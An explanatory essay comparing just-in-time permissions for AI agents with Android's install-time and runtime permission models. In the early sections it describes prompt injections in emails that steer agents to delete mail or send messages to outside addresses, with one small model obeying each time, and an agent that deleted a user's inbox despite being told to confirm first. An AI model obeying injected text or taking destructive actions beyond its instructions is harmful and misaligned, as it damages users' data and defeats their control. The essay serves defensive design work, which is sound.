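# Just-in-time permissions for AI agents compared with install-time permissions on phones

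## Permissions, least privilege and what an AI agent is allowed to do

A permission authorises software to perform a kind of operation on a resource, such as reading a mailbox or using a phone's camera. The main ways of granting permissions differ in timing. Early Android phones showed the user all of an app's permissions at installation. Later versions ask about the sensitive ones while the app is running. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks for a user, have prompted discussion of just-in-time permissions, which an agent receives only when a task needs them and loses afterwards.

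Suppose a user asks an agent to answer the latest email about an event next week. The agent has to read a message and send a reply. Gmail gives outside programs access through scopes, which are named sets of operations a program may perform for a user. Google's documentation lists one scope for viewing messages and settings and another for sending mail. Together they cover the task, and neither allows deletion. There is also a full-access scope, which lets a program read, compose, send and permanently delete all the mail in the account. An agent with this scope can answer the email, but it can also empty the mailbox, and Gmail will treat the deletion as authorised. Google advises developers to request full access only if their program must permanently delete mail without moving it to the trash first, because narrower scopes cover every other action.

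*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same case to illustrate its permission system for agents. The agent starts with no permissions. It plans to list and open messages, and the user approves read-only access. The email is an invitation to a film night, with an added line telling the agent to delete the message after replying and to put that into its plan. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in content an agent reads that steers it away from the user's request. The agent revises its plan to send a reply and then delete the message. Because it has only read access, it has to ask the user for permission to do both. The user finds the request to delete odd and refuses, which stops the task, so the reply isn't sent either. An agent with full access from the start would have deleted the message without asking. The example is only an illustration, and it relies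 on the user reading the permission request.

### What a permission system does

In a permission system, someone asks for access to a resource, someone decides whether to allow it, and something enforces the decision. Much of the vocabulary comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They treat a permission as one form of access, so permission to read a file is separate from permission to write to it. Granting a permission authorises that access, and revoking it takes the authorisation away. To explain enforcement, they picture a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard who needs some way of recognising who may pass. Two of their design rules apply directly to agents. The default should be no access, and every access to every object should be checked.

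Another of those rules, least privilege, requires every program and every user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main argument for it is that it limits the damage from program errors and human mistakes. For example, a faulty program cannot delete mail if it has no permission to do so. Least privilege also helps investigators, because fewer programs could have caused any given misuse. Saltzer and Schroeder did not present their rules as absolute. They treated a breach as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review the design. A breach of least privilege is usually called over-privilege, which means holding permissions that the job does not require.

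In the email case, the user decides, the mailbox is the resource, and Gmail enforces the decision. It is less obvious who is making the request. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that four separate parties may be behind one request: the user who wanted something done, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials, and the service that receives the call. Gmail can check that the credentials are valid, but not whether the user wanted this particular message deleted. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue for deciding whether to allow each action as it arises, instead of granting broad trust at the outset.

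### Agents, tool calls and connectors

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program with a defined set of inputs, such as one that searches the web or sends an email, and a tool call is the agent's request to run it. Ordinary software around the model combines the user's request, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools into a text. The model reads this text and writes a tool call. The software runs the tool and appends the result to the text. The model then reads the full text again and chooses its next step. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the software reaches its step limit.

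The model has no direct access to the mailbox because other software carries out its calls, so permissions can be checked before a call runs. But the text of an incoming email ends up in the same running text as the user's instructions. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all of them mix trusted and untrusted material in this way, which makes prompt injection possible.

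A written instruction is a poor substitute for a permission. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began rapidly deleting her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was too large for it. No attacker was involved. Her rule was only text for the model to follow, and the agent was already able to delete email. Pirch and colleagues note more generally that only the model applies the safety guidance such agents keep in text files, and that later text can override it. A permission checker, by contrast, is ordinary software outside the language model that allows or blocks each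 tool call, whatever the model has concluded.

Agents usually reach online accounts through connectors, which link an agent to a user's account at a service such as Gmail or Slack. To set one up, the user generally signs in to the service and agrees to certain scopes. The service then issues an access token, a digital credential tied to those scopes. According to Zhu and colleagues, ChatGPT and Claude users approve a predefined set of permissions at the first connection, and later tool calls proceed without further confirmation. This is a standing grant, which stays in force between tasks until someone revokes it. Companies do much the same with their own agents. According to Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, they typically configure an agent once, with credentials for every tool its role might require.

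### Five questions for comparing permission models

Phone apps and agents differ in many ways, but any scheme for giving them permissions has to answer the same five questions.

| | Install-time permission | Runtime permission | Just-in-time permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What does the grant cover?** | Everything on the developer's list | One sensitive permission, such as the camera | The operations the current task needs |
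| **When does it happen?** | At installation or update | While the app is running, usually at first use | When the task reaches the need |
| **Who decides?** | The user, on the list as a whole | The user, one permission at a time | The user, or software acting on the user's behalf |
| **How long does it last?** | As long as the app stays installed | Usually until the user revokes it | Until the task or step is over |
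| **What enforces it?** | The operating system | The operating system | A permission checker, the online service, or both |

For access to sensitive data, the current comparison for an AI agent is with a phone that asks permission at the time of use, although people who compare the two often have install-time permissions in mind. According to Android's documentation, users consented to permissions classed as "dangerous" at installation in version 5.1 and earlier. Since version 6.0, released in 2015, apps have had to request these permissions while running. Android's current developer guide still includes a class of install-time permissions, which the system grants automatically when the app is installed.

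Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an app generally does a fixed set of things. Its developer can therefore list the permissions it needs and show them to the user at installation, and an analyst can check the list against the code. An agent has no such list, because it works from requests in ordinary language, and the requests change. In their example, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, that the work is done. The agent needs to open that page and write in the comment box, and it should have no access to anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires the agent to read but not write. Nobody could have drawn up either set of permissions before hearing the request. An install-time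 list for this agent would have to include almost every permission to cover whatever a user might ask.

The just-in-time column describes an aim, and real systems fall between the columns. For instance, when an agent needs a new permission, MiniScope lets the user allow it once, allow it for the session, always allow it, or refuse. A user who picks "always allow" gives the agent a standing permission, even though the request was made just in time.

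### How much and when

Least privilege and just-in-time permission are easy to confuse because both reduce an agent's access. Least privilege limits how much access the agent has, while just-in-time permission limits when it has that access, so an agent can satisfy one without satisfying the other.

An agent that receives full access to Gmail when the user asks for a reply, and loses it once the reply is sent, has access at the right time but too much of it. During that short period, it can delete everything. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the opposite case, where the amount of access is right but the timing is wrong. An agent must read an object, change a configuration and send a message, and each step needs exactly one permission. The total excess is the number of permissions the agent could use but does not need at each step, added up over all the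 steps. If Aₜ is the set of permissions available at step t and Pₜ is the set that step requires, the total is Σₜ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|.

If the agent receives all three permissions at the start and keeps them, it has two more than it needs at every step, for a total of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Its privileges are still minimal for the task as a whole, because the task uses all three. If it instead receives each permission when first needed and then keeps it, the total falls to 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. These are permissions left over from earlier steps, so the agent can still read and reconfigure while it is sending the message. The total reaches zero only if each permission also expires at the end of its step. Granting a permission on first use and then keeping it is roughly how runtime permissions work on a phone. It also appears to fit the advice in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to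 tools, which *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) summarises as starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed. In that form, the advice does not cover when a permission should end.

Whether an agent meets Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of least privilege depends on what counts as "the job". If the job is a role in a company, the credentials Noyan described could qualify, although most tasks would use few of them. The agent that holds three permissions throughout qualifies if the job is one task, but not if it is a single step, because least privilege would then also require just-in-time grants. The 1975 wording doesn't specify which reading is correct, which is a reason to state separately how much access an agent has and when it has it.

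Yu and colleagues also replayed 12 workflows of four to seven steps each, from storage, communication and cloud operations. An agent with every permission in its domain had an average excess-permission total of about 117. Restricting it to the task's own permissions reduced this to 26, granting them on first need reduced it to 13, and adding expiry after each step reduced it to 0. Permissions already past their last use accounted for 13 of the total in every arrangement without expiry, so narrowing the grant did not reduce that part. The exact figures mean little outside the study, since the researchers wrote the workflows and specified in advance which permission each step required for the expiring version. The pattern holds because a permission remains usable until it expires or is withdrawn, however carefully it was chosen.

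They then gave a small language model, Qwen2 7B, a simulated mail task: read a message, draft a reply, send it after approval, and archive the original. In 12 runs, a fake delivery receipt appeared after the approved reply was sent, with an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to do so every time. The message went out in the nine runs where the model still had permission to send, and in six of those it had only permissions that the task required at some step. In the three runs where the permission had expired, the checker blocked the message and the model went on to archive the original as asked. The test covered one task and one model, and all three repetitions of each arrangement came out alike, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often. The fake receipt arrived after the sending step was over. If it had arrived while the model still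 needed to send, expiry alone would not have stopped the second message.

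## Static permissions granted when a mobile app is installed

Before 2015, Android users made a single decision about an app's permissions when installing it. The developer listed the permissions, the phone or app store showed the list to the user, and the operating system enforced it for as long as the app stayed installed.

### From the manifest to the permission check

The developer's list is part of the manifest, a file packaged with the app. An app has no permissions by default, so it cannot read contacts or use the network unless the developer requests permission in the manifest. Android's *System Permissions*, a developer guide from the install-time period, gives the example of an app that monitors incoming text messages. Its manifest needs a single line to request the RECEIVE_SMS permission. The line does not specify what the app will do with the messages.

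*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) describes what users of the Android Market, now Google Play, saw when they installed an app. The app's first page had a description, screenshots, reviews and a download button. Pressing the button opened a second page that listed the permissions under large headings such as "Services that cost you money". Each permission had a short label in smaller type, and tapping it opened a longer explanation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. When another app store did not show the list, the phone's own installer did.

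Android gives each app its own Linux user ID during installation. Android is built on Linux, which can keep different users' files separate on one computer. Android uses the same mechanism to separate apps, so by default one app cannot open another's files. A developer who signs two apps with the same key can ask for them to share an ID, and Android then treats them as a single app for security purposes.

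A separate user ID protects an app's files, but the phone also has shared resources, such as the GPS receiver. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (Im, Chen and Wallach, 2018) describes how an app gets the phone's location. The app sends a request to the location manager, a system service, which checks whether the app has a location permission and, if so, reads the GPS receiver and returns the answer. The app cannot bypass this check because the system lets only the location manager read the receiver. The check happens at each request but never involves the user, so an app with the permission can get the location at any time, while requests from an app without it fail.

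Permission checks have to happen outside the app. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) explains that every app runs with a copy of Android's function library, and a check placed there would be useless because the app could contact the system process directly. The paper also found that Android had no central place for checking permissions. The checks were spread throughout the system's code, so the protection depended on Android's programmers having put one everywhere it was needed. To grant internet access, Android instead added the app to a Linux group that could open network connections, and the Linux kernel enforced the restriction.

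An app could also give another app access to specific data that the second app's install-time permissions did not cover. For example, when a user opened an image attached to an email, the mail app could give an image viewer access to that one image, so the viewer did not need permission to read mail. Android strongly recommended this method to developers to reduce the permissions that apps needed. The install-time system therefore included a small just-in-time mechanism, although it worked only if the app holding the data supported it.

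### Permission classes and internet access

Android 2.2, which Felt and colleagues tested in 2011, had 134 permissions in three classes. The classes still exist, but Android 6.0 changed how the system treats dangerous permissions.

| Class | Example | Up to Android 5.1 | Since Android 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | Changing the wallpaper | Granted at installation | Granted at installation |
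| **Dangerous** | Reading contacts | Granted at installation, if the user accepted the list | The app must ask while running |
| **Signature** | Deleting other apps | Mostly limited to pre-installed apps | Limited to apps with a matching signature |

A signature is a cryptographic mark that identifies an app's developer. The user cannot grant or refuse a signature permission. According to Android's current guide, an app receives one only if it has the same signing certificate as the app or operating system that defined the permission.

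Android now classifies internet access as a normal permission, a category its guide describes as posing very little risk to privacy. In 2011, the installation page listed internet access as "Full Internet access". *DPERM* (Bogdănaş, 2017) reports that since Android 6.0, the phone has granted it at installation, along with permissions such as the ability to vibrate. The app store shows a notice on the app's page, but the user gets no prompt.

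That description fits internet access on its own, but the risk changes when an app can also read private data. Suppose a user allows a messaging app to read the phone's contacts to find friends. The app already has internet access, so it can also upload the whole address book to its developer. Android asks the user whether the app may read the contacts, but not whether it may send them anywhere. *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (Hong, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) points out that an app can use sensitive data for several purposes once it has access. Android also does not distinguish the developer's own code from code the developer has included from an outside company, such as an advertising network.

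### The case for a fixed list

A fixed list lets someone examine an app's permissions before the app runs. Kirin, a research tool, read the list during installation and compared it with a set of security rules. An app store can do the same for every app it offers. In 2011 Google did not review apps and relied on the installation page to warn users. Hong and colleagues note that in 2018 Google limited the purposes for which apps could access text messages, contacts and phone functions. Developers still have to list dangerous permissions in the manifest, so this kind of review remains possible with runtime prompts.

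The permission list also protects people who never read it. An app without permission to send text messages cannot send them, and neither can an attacker who takes control of the app through a bug. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for least privilege.

Google gave several reasons for asking at installation. According to the Android Open Source Project's *App security*, users at that point have not yet committed to the app mentally or financially, and can easily compare it with alternatives. Google also wanted people to switch freely between apps, and thought repeated confirmations would slow them down. It was also concerned that people who see too many prompts start pressing "OK" on all of them. The older developer guide said that granting permissions at runtime would complicate the user experience "to the detriment of security".

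Finally, an app cannot add permissions to its list while it is running. The developer has to release an update, and in 2011 an update that requested more permissions did not install automatically. This arrangement had two weaknesses. First, Android itself sometimes added permissions to existing apps. For example, when it began to restrict access to shared storage, it gave the new storage permission to older apps so that they would continue to work, whether or not they used shared storage. Second, as Felt and colleagues observed in 2011, the update rule gave developers a reason to request permissions early, since a longer initial list meant fewer interrupted updates later.

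### Permissions that apps did not need

The 2011 study compared the permissions developers listed with those their apps could use. The researchers first had to find out which permission each Android function required, because the official documentation gave this for only 78 functions. They altered a copy of Android 2.2 to record every permission check, then ran automated tests on its functions. The tests covered 85% of the functions available to apps and found 1,259 that required a permission.

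The researchers then built Stowaway, a tool that reads a compiled app, finds the protected functions and data that its code could use, and looks up the permissions they require. A permission is unnecessary if the app's manifest requests it but the code could not need it. For example, if an app requests camera and internet access but contains code only for internet access, the camera permission is unnecessary.

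"Android Permissions Demystified" used a tool called Stowaway to look for over-privileged apps, meaning those that request permissions they don't need. It tested 940 apps from the Android Market, most of them popular free ones. The researchers checked the tool's warnings for 40 randomly chosen apps by reading the code. Stowaway had flagged 18 of these apps, and 17 were over-privileged. Three of its 42 warnings about individual permissions were wrong, an error rate of 7%. Stowaway flagged 323 of the other 900 apps, or 35.8%.

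Some of those 900 results were less certain, because an app can choose which function to call while it is running, and a tool that only reads the code may miss the call. Of the 795 apps without this problem, 32.7% were over-privileged, or about 30% after allowing for the 7% error rate. "About a third" is therefore reasonable for these apps, although they were not a random sample of the Market. Among the over-privileged apps in this group of 795, 56% had one unnecessary permission, and 94% had four or fewer.

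Many of the extra permissions came from confusion. Developers requested permissions whose names sounded relevant, or copied incorrect advice from message boards. Some left in permissions they had used only for testing. Others requested permissions for tasks that a different app performed. For example, 81% of the apps with an unnecessary camera permission contained code to open the phone's built-in Camera app, which takes the picture and is the app that needs the permission. About 8% of the over-privileged apps requested location permissions that Android had retired in 2008.

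Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were generally trying to follow least privilege and that better documentation would help. They took the small number of extra permissions per app as a sign that install-time permissions could work. The evidence supports their view of developers' intentions, but Stowaway defined need generously, counting a permission as necessary if any code in the app could use it, including an advertising company's code. It also didn't measure how long an app kept a permission after using it, so an app could read the user's location once, keep the permission for two years and still pass the test. From the user's point of view, over-privilege probably affected more than one app in three.

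### Whether users read and understood the list

In the 2012 study, Felt and colleagues examined whether the installation page helped people decide. In September 2011, they surveyed 308 Android users in the United States and Canada, whom they recruited through advertisements inside apps. Because people tend to exaggerate their concern about security in surveys, the researchers also interviewed and observed 25 users in the San Francisco Bay Area the following month. These participants believed that the study was about how people choose apps.

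In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory study, participants installed a coupon app on their own phones while describing what they were doing. After the researchers excluded one person who had never installed an app without help, four of the remaining 24 participants (17%) had looked at the permissions. Ten knew that the page listed permissions but did not look at them, and the other ten did not know that the page listed them. The two methods gave similar results, although the laboratory sample was small and its margin of error runs from 5% to 37%.

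Of the ten people who knew about the permission list but didn't look at it, three said they used to read it. The researchers suggest that these three may have grown tired of the warnings, which appeared for about 90% of apps. This is approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many prompts. Google had moved permission requests to installation partly to avoid this problem, but people installed many apps and saw a similar page almost every time.

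The survey asked each respondent three questions, chosen at random from a set of 11, about what particular permissions allowed. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. On average, respondents answered 21% of the questions correctly, and only eight (2.6%) of the 302 people who answered all three got them all right. About half of all answers included at least one correct option, so many people partly understood what a permission meant.

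The large headings caused some of the confusion. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money". Thirty respondents correctly said that it let an app place calls, but 27 thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card. For the camera question, the researchers themselves had wrongly assumed that an app needed permission to see or delete photos taken by other apps. They later discovered that any app could do this.

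The laboratory participants also explained the permissions of an app they had recently used. Their average score was 39%, even though they knew what the app did. The researchers then asked whether the app could send text messages without the participant's knowledge, and nine of the 25 answered correctly. Eleven wrongly believed that an app could send them without the permission to do so. Some thought internet access included that permission, and others thought a permission to read the phone's status did. One of the eleven had some experience developing Android apps. To know that an app cannot do something, a user has to know that a separate permission exists for it, and few people could remember a list of more than a hundred permissions.

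The page did influence some decisions. In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had once decided against an app because of its permissions. This figure is probably too high, because the question came after the quiz about permissions. Only five of the 25 laboratory participants could describe a time they had done so. Two of those five understood permissions very poorly, including one who could not describe any permission correctly.

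Felt and colleagues considered the system neither a complete success nor a complete failure. Five of the 25 participants knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well, and the researchers thought such people might protect others by writing reviews. This was plausible, since 22 participants read reviews while choosing an app, and six had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. The researchers did not test whether a warning in a review would stop people from installing a harmful app.

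### Why a shorter list was not enough

Over-privilege and poor consent are different problems. A developer can remove unnecessary permissions without involving the user, and a tool such as Stowaway can help. But even if an app requests only the permissions it needs, the user cannot learn from the list what the app will do with them.

One task in the laboratory study was to install an app that helps people find their parked car. Such an app needs the phone's location, but the user has to decide whether to allow access before using the app, and cannot tell from the word "location" whether it will check once when they park or track them all day. Hong and colleagues trace this problem to the manifest, which lists the data an app requests but not the purpose. They propose that developers choose from a fixed set of purposes, such as "advertising", and state whether the data is for the app itself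 or for an outside company.

Explaining the purpose of each permission would not fix an excessive list either. A user might understand exactly why a shopping app wants to take a photo and still grant it a camera permission that it doesn't need because the phone's Camera app takes the photo for it.

The problem was worse because a user who objected to one permission had to give up the whole app. Researchers had already proposed letting users refuse permissions individually, but Felt and colleagues advised against this until users understood permissions better, because it would complicate the page without giving people more real control. Their results support this advice for a list that people read at installation. They are weaker evidence about a permission request that appears when someone presses a button to take a photo, because no participant saw one. Participants in the laboratory study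 knew the apps whose permissions they explained, but they were reading a list in the phone's settings rather than using the feature that needed the permission.

Felt and colleagues cite several studies that support Google's worry about prompts during use. In these studies, people clicked through security warnings that interrupted a task. But most people in Felt and colleagues' own study ignored the installation page too, so asking early had not solved the problem. Asking early had also removed context, because the page didn't connect permissions to the features that would use them.

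## How phones moved to asking at the time of use

Google had argued that prompts during use would interrupt people and train them to press "OK", but Apple used them in iOS, the iPhone's operating system. A prompt appeared the first time an app tried to use one of a few kinds of data, such as location, contacts or photos (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, *Android Permissions Remystified*, 2015). Android adopted such prompts with version 6.0 in 2015. Google has since shortened or narrowed many of the permissions that users grant through them.

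### How a runtime request works

*Runtime Permission Issues in Android Apps* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) divides an Android permission request into four steps. The developer still lists the permission in the manifest. Before the app uses a protected function, it has to check whether it has the permission. If it doesn't, it has Android show a prompt. The app then receives the user's answer and has to handle either a yes or a no. For example, when a user first presses the record button in a voice-memo app, the app finds that it lacks the microphone permission and triggers the prompt. If the user refuses, the app should keep working without recording. Apps did not have to handle such refusals under the install-time model.

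Android displays the permission prompt, and Hong and colleagues note that developers cannot change it. Developers can choose when it appears and show their own explanation first. On iOS, developers can put a short explanation inside the prompt.

Once the user agrees, Android enforces the permission much as it did under the install-time model, but the user can now withdraw that one permission in the phone's settings and keep the app. According to CommonsWare's developer guide *Dangerous Permissions*, Android shuts down a running app when it loses a permission, so the app does not have to handle the loss in the middle of a task.

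Android groups dangerous permissions to limit how many questions it asks. According to Google's design guide, Material Design's *Permissions*, the SMS group covers both sending and viewing messages. If an app requests both, the user cannot let it view messages without also letting it send them.

### One answer for every later use

In late 2014, when Android still granted permissions at installation, Wijesekera and colleagues studied how often apps used protected data and whether people would have allowed it. They modified Android 4.1 to record every permission check, and 36 people used phones running it as their main phones for a week. The recruitment advertisement did not mention privacy. The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 permissions that Felt and others had recommended for runtime prompts.

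The phones recorded 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. In 75.1% of them, the person had no sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off. Many of these out-of-sight requests were harmless, and the most common one only checked the phone's network connection. But apps also made about 11,600 sensitive requests per person per day, involving location, text messages or browser history, and 77% of those were out of sight. Android showed an icon when an app used the GPS receiver, but the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests, because most went to other sources that can reveal a location, such as mobile masts and nearby Wi-Fi networks.

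At the end of the week, participants looked at their screenshots, learned what data an app had used at that moment, and said whether they would have prevented it. They would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%, and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. In about half of the 149 cases, they thought the app did not need the data for what it was doing. For example, one participant did not know why an alarm clock needed their location. In about a third of the cases, they considered the data private.

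Participants gave up nothing by objecting, since no app stopped working. Some objections may also have been mistaken. Before learning which permission an app had used, participants tried to guess it from the screenshot, and they guessed correctly for only 24% of the requests they wanted to block. The 35% therefore measures how often access went against people's wishes as they understood the situation, not how often apps misused data.

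A prompt at first use would have missed much of this. Someone looking for lunch might reasonably let a restaurant app use their location, but that answer also lets the app check their location at night, when they aren't using it. Participants would have blocked 29% of requests from an app they were using, but 43% of requests from an app that was out of sight while they used the phone for something else. Knowing which app made the request and whether it was visible improved the researchers' statistical model of these answers, but adding the type of permission did not. A first-use prompt covers a type of permission and usually appears while the app is visible, but the answer applies whether the app is visible or not.

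Phones could not practically ask every time an app requested access. Even if a prompt appeared only when an app obtained sensitive data, each person would have seen about 5,100 prompts a day, or one every 17 seconds. Wijesekera and colleagues suggested prompting only when an access was likely to surprise the user. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposed a model that infers when the context has changed.

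### Shorter and narrower grants

Google mostly chose simpler limits that did not require software to predict what the user wanted. In Android 10, users could choose to give an app the phone's location only while the app was in use. Most other permissions could still only be allowed or denied. In Android 11, an app had to request ordinary location access before making a separate request for background access, which sent the user to the phone's settings. Google's app store also began to require developers to get approval for background location, according to the Android Developers Blog (2020). These changes addressed background access only for location.

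Android 11 also added an "Only this time" option for location, the microphone and the camera, according to Google's Android Developers documentation. The permission lasts until the app leaves the foreground, and the app has to ask again the next time.

Android 11 introduced automatic reset, which withdraws an app's runtime permissions after a few months without use. In December 2021, Google began extending it to phones running versions as old as Android 6.0 (Google, 2021). It is on by default for apps built for Android 11 or later, and users can turn it on for apps built for earlier versions. If someone installs a parking app for one trip and forgets about it, the app eventually loses access to their location, but an app they open once a month keeps its permissions even if it no longer needs them.

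A grant can also cover less precise data. A weather app can work with an approximate location, while a navigation app needs an exact one, and Android lets apps request either. In Android 17, Google is changing how the phone calculates approximate location and adding an indicator that appears whenever a non-system app uses location. According to Android Developers, users can tap the indicator to see which apps have used their location recently. Unlike the old GPS icon, the indicator appears even when the app doesn't use the GPS receiver.

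### How people answer the prompts

*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) examined permission decisions that people made on their own phones. Between November 2019 and May 2020, 1,719 people in ten countries and regions ran the researchers' app for 30 days on phones with Android 6.0 to 10. The app logged each decision and followed about 30% of them with a short survey.

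Participants refused permission in 16.7% of about 36,000 decisions. They refused about 15% of the prompts. The other decisions, 8% of the total, were changes they made in the phone's settings, and a larger share of those were refusals. Counting both kinds of decision, the refusal rate was 30% for the microphone and 12% for storage, and it ranged from 12% in the United States to 33% in Hong Kong. The sample probably left out many of the most cautious people, because participants had to let a research app monitor their phones in return for $10.

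When people granted a permission, the reason they gave most often was that they wanted a feature that needed it (37% of grants). When they refused, they most often said that they could change their minds later (27%), that they did not use the feature (25%) or that the app should not need the permission (23%). Few said they had just wanted the prompt to go away. These results are hard to compare with the 17% who had looked at the installation page, because people have to answer a runtime prompt to continue and may do so without reading it.

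The variation in participants' answers is better evidence. They refused 26.9% of the requests they had not expected, compared with 12.2% of those they had expected. For 4,892 requests, participants reported their expectations both at installation and when the prompt appeared. In a quarter of these cases, they had not expected the request at installation but did by the time it appeared. This supports asking during use, when people know more about what the app does.

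Explanations seemed to make participants much less likely to refuse. They refused 7.1% of requests that came after an explanation from the app and 15.4% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the type of permission and for differences between people and between apps. But some apps explain the request on a screen with buttons such as "Yes" and "Not now", and show Android's prompt only to people who choose "Yes". The figures leave out people who refused on that first screen.

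Cao and colleagues found 540 of these early refusals among the messages in English. They did not adjust the refusal rates to include them because only 15% of apps showed explanations, but the comparison depends on those apps. They recorded 1,804 explanations that led to a decision in Android's prompt. Counting the 540 early refusals as well would raise the refusal rate for explained requests to roughly 28%, well above the rate for unexplained ones. The two counts may not match exactly, but the increase is large enough that the study cannot show whether explanations make people more willing to agree or only move the refusal to an earlier screen.

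In 24% of cases, participants who granted a permission said they would have preferred to grant it temporarily. They said this more often when they felt uncomfortable about the grant. Only about 11% of participants had Android 10, which let them limit location access to when the app was in use, but they chose that limit for two-thirds of the location permissions they granted.

### The user's own action as the grant

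Phones often prompt users to approve something they have just requested. Someone who presses the camera button in a messaging app has already shown that they want to take a photo. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed treating that press as permission to use the camera.

In their design, the app reserves a space on the screen, and a trusted part of the system draws the camera button there. When the user presses the button, the system takes one picture and gives it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it cannot take another picture later. For video, access begins when the user starts recording and ends when they stop. The researchers built a working version in an experimental operating system, with similar buttons for location, copying and pasting, and choosing files.

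This only works if the button is genuine and the user meant to press it. A malicious app might cover the button with a misleading label, or make it appear just as the user is about to tap something else. The system therefore activates the button only when it is fully visible and has stayed in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. It also accepts only physical input, so an app cannot fake a press. An app could still trick users despite these rules. A tic-tac-toe game could use location buttons as its circles, so that players give away their location by playing. Roesner and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that apps can also trick people into accepting ordinary prompts.

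To see how many apps could work this way, the researchers went through the menus of 100 popular Android apps and found 143 uses of protected resources. In 62% of these uses, access directly followed a user action. Another 8% ran on a schedule, such as a regular backup, and 8% needed permanent access, for example to check incoming text messages. The rest served purposes such as advertising or had no purpose they could identify. They concluded that only five of the apps would need permanent access if the others used the researchers' design.

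That is compatible with the 77% of sensitive requests that Wijesekera and colleagues recorded out of the user's sight. Roesner and colleagues counted each feature once, whereas Wijesekera and colleagues counted requests, and a single background feature can make thousands of those a day. Roesner and colleagues' design would therefore suit most features but not cover most of the requests that apps were making. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* similarly recommends separate authorisation for background use, and suggests that apps may not need prompts for resources they use mostly in response to the user.

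A camera button that grants access when the user presses it is the closest that phones came to task-scoped permission. The press identifies the app, the resource and the moment, and the grant covers one picture, so nobody has to remember to revoke it. The same approach could work for an agent that drafts an email if the user then presses the mail service's own send button, because the press would authorise that one message. It would not work for an agent that answers email overnight, because the user makes one request in the evening and is not there to press a button for each reply.

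### Pickers and the location button

Android already applied part of this idea through what Google's Material Design guide calls "implied permission". When a user takes a picture or selects a contact, the action makes their intention clear, so the guide advises against a prompt. Apps commonly do this with a picker, in which the system shows the user's photos or contacts and the app receives only the ones the user chooses.

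The technology blog post *Android 17’s Contacts Picker* (FixTechByte, 2025) describes the contact picker in Android 17 as an extension of the approach used in Android's photo picker. According to the technology news site Android Authority, an app can request only certain details, such as phone numbers, for the contacts the user selects. Before the release, the site had reported that the app would get a one-time copy of this data, without later changes. A messaging app that once needed the whole address book to find a user's friends could then upload only the contacts the user had picked.

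Developers have often had little reason to choose the narrower option. Google is therefore also changing its store rules, according to Malwarebytes' *Android 17 ends all-or-nothing access to your contacts* (2026). Apps will have to use the picker or Android's sharing menu as their main way to reach contacts. Only apps that cannot work without the full list will be allowed to request it.

*Redefining Location Privacy* (Clifford and Rulhania, 2026) announced a button in Android 17 that gives an app one-time access to the user's location. A user who wants to search nearby can press it to share a precise location for that search. Gadget Hacks, a technology site, describes this as replacing the prompt with a tap that leaves no lasting permission. The button is very close to what Roesner and colleagues proposed 14 years earlier, but it will appear only in apps whose developers add it.

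### What the change fixed and what it broke

With runtime permissions, a user can refuse one permission without giving up the app, and usually has some idea why the app is asking. The prompts do not limit what an app does with the data afterwards or prevent it from having more permissions than it needs. Users can still misunderstand what permissions allow. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, which drew on interviews and surveys of 1,559 people, identified several common misunderstandings of runtime permissions.

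The change required developers to rewrite their apps. Bogdănaş explains that Android shows the prompt only after the section of code that requested it has finished running. An app cannot pause mid-task to wait for the answer, so developers had to split the task into a part before the prompt and a part after it. By November 2016, only 25% of the 1,980 apps in F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, had moved to the new model. But most of the apps used no dangerous permissions, so many developers had little reason to hurry.

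Older apps still received their permissions at installation, even on newer phones, but users could now withdraw them. To keep these apps from crashing, Android often returned an empty result instead of an error, so an app without access to the user's contacts might behave as if the address book were empty. This also made mistakes in new apps harder to find, because a missing permission check did not always cause a visible failure.

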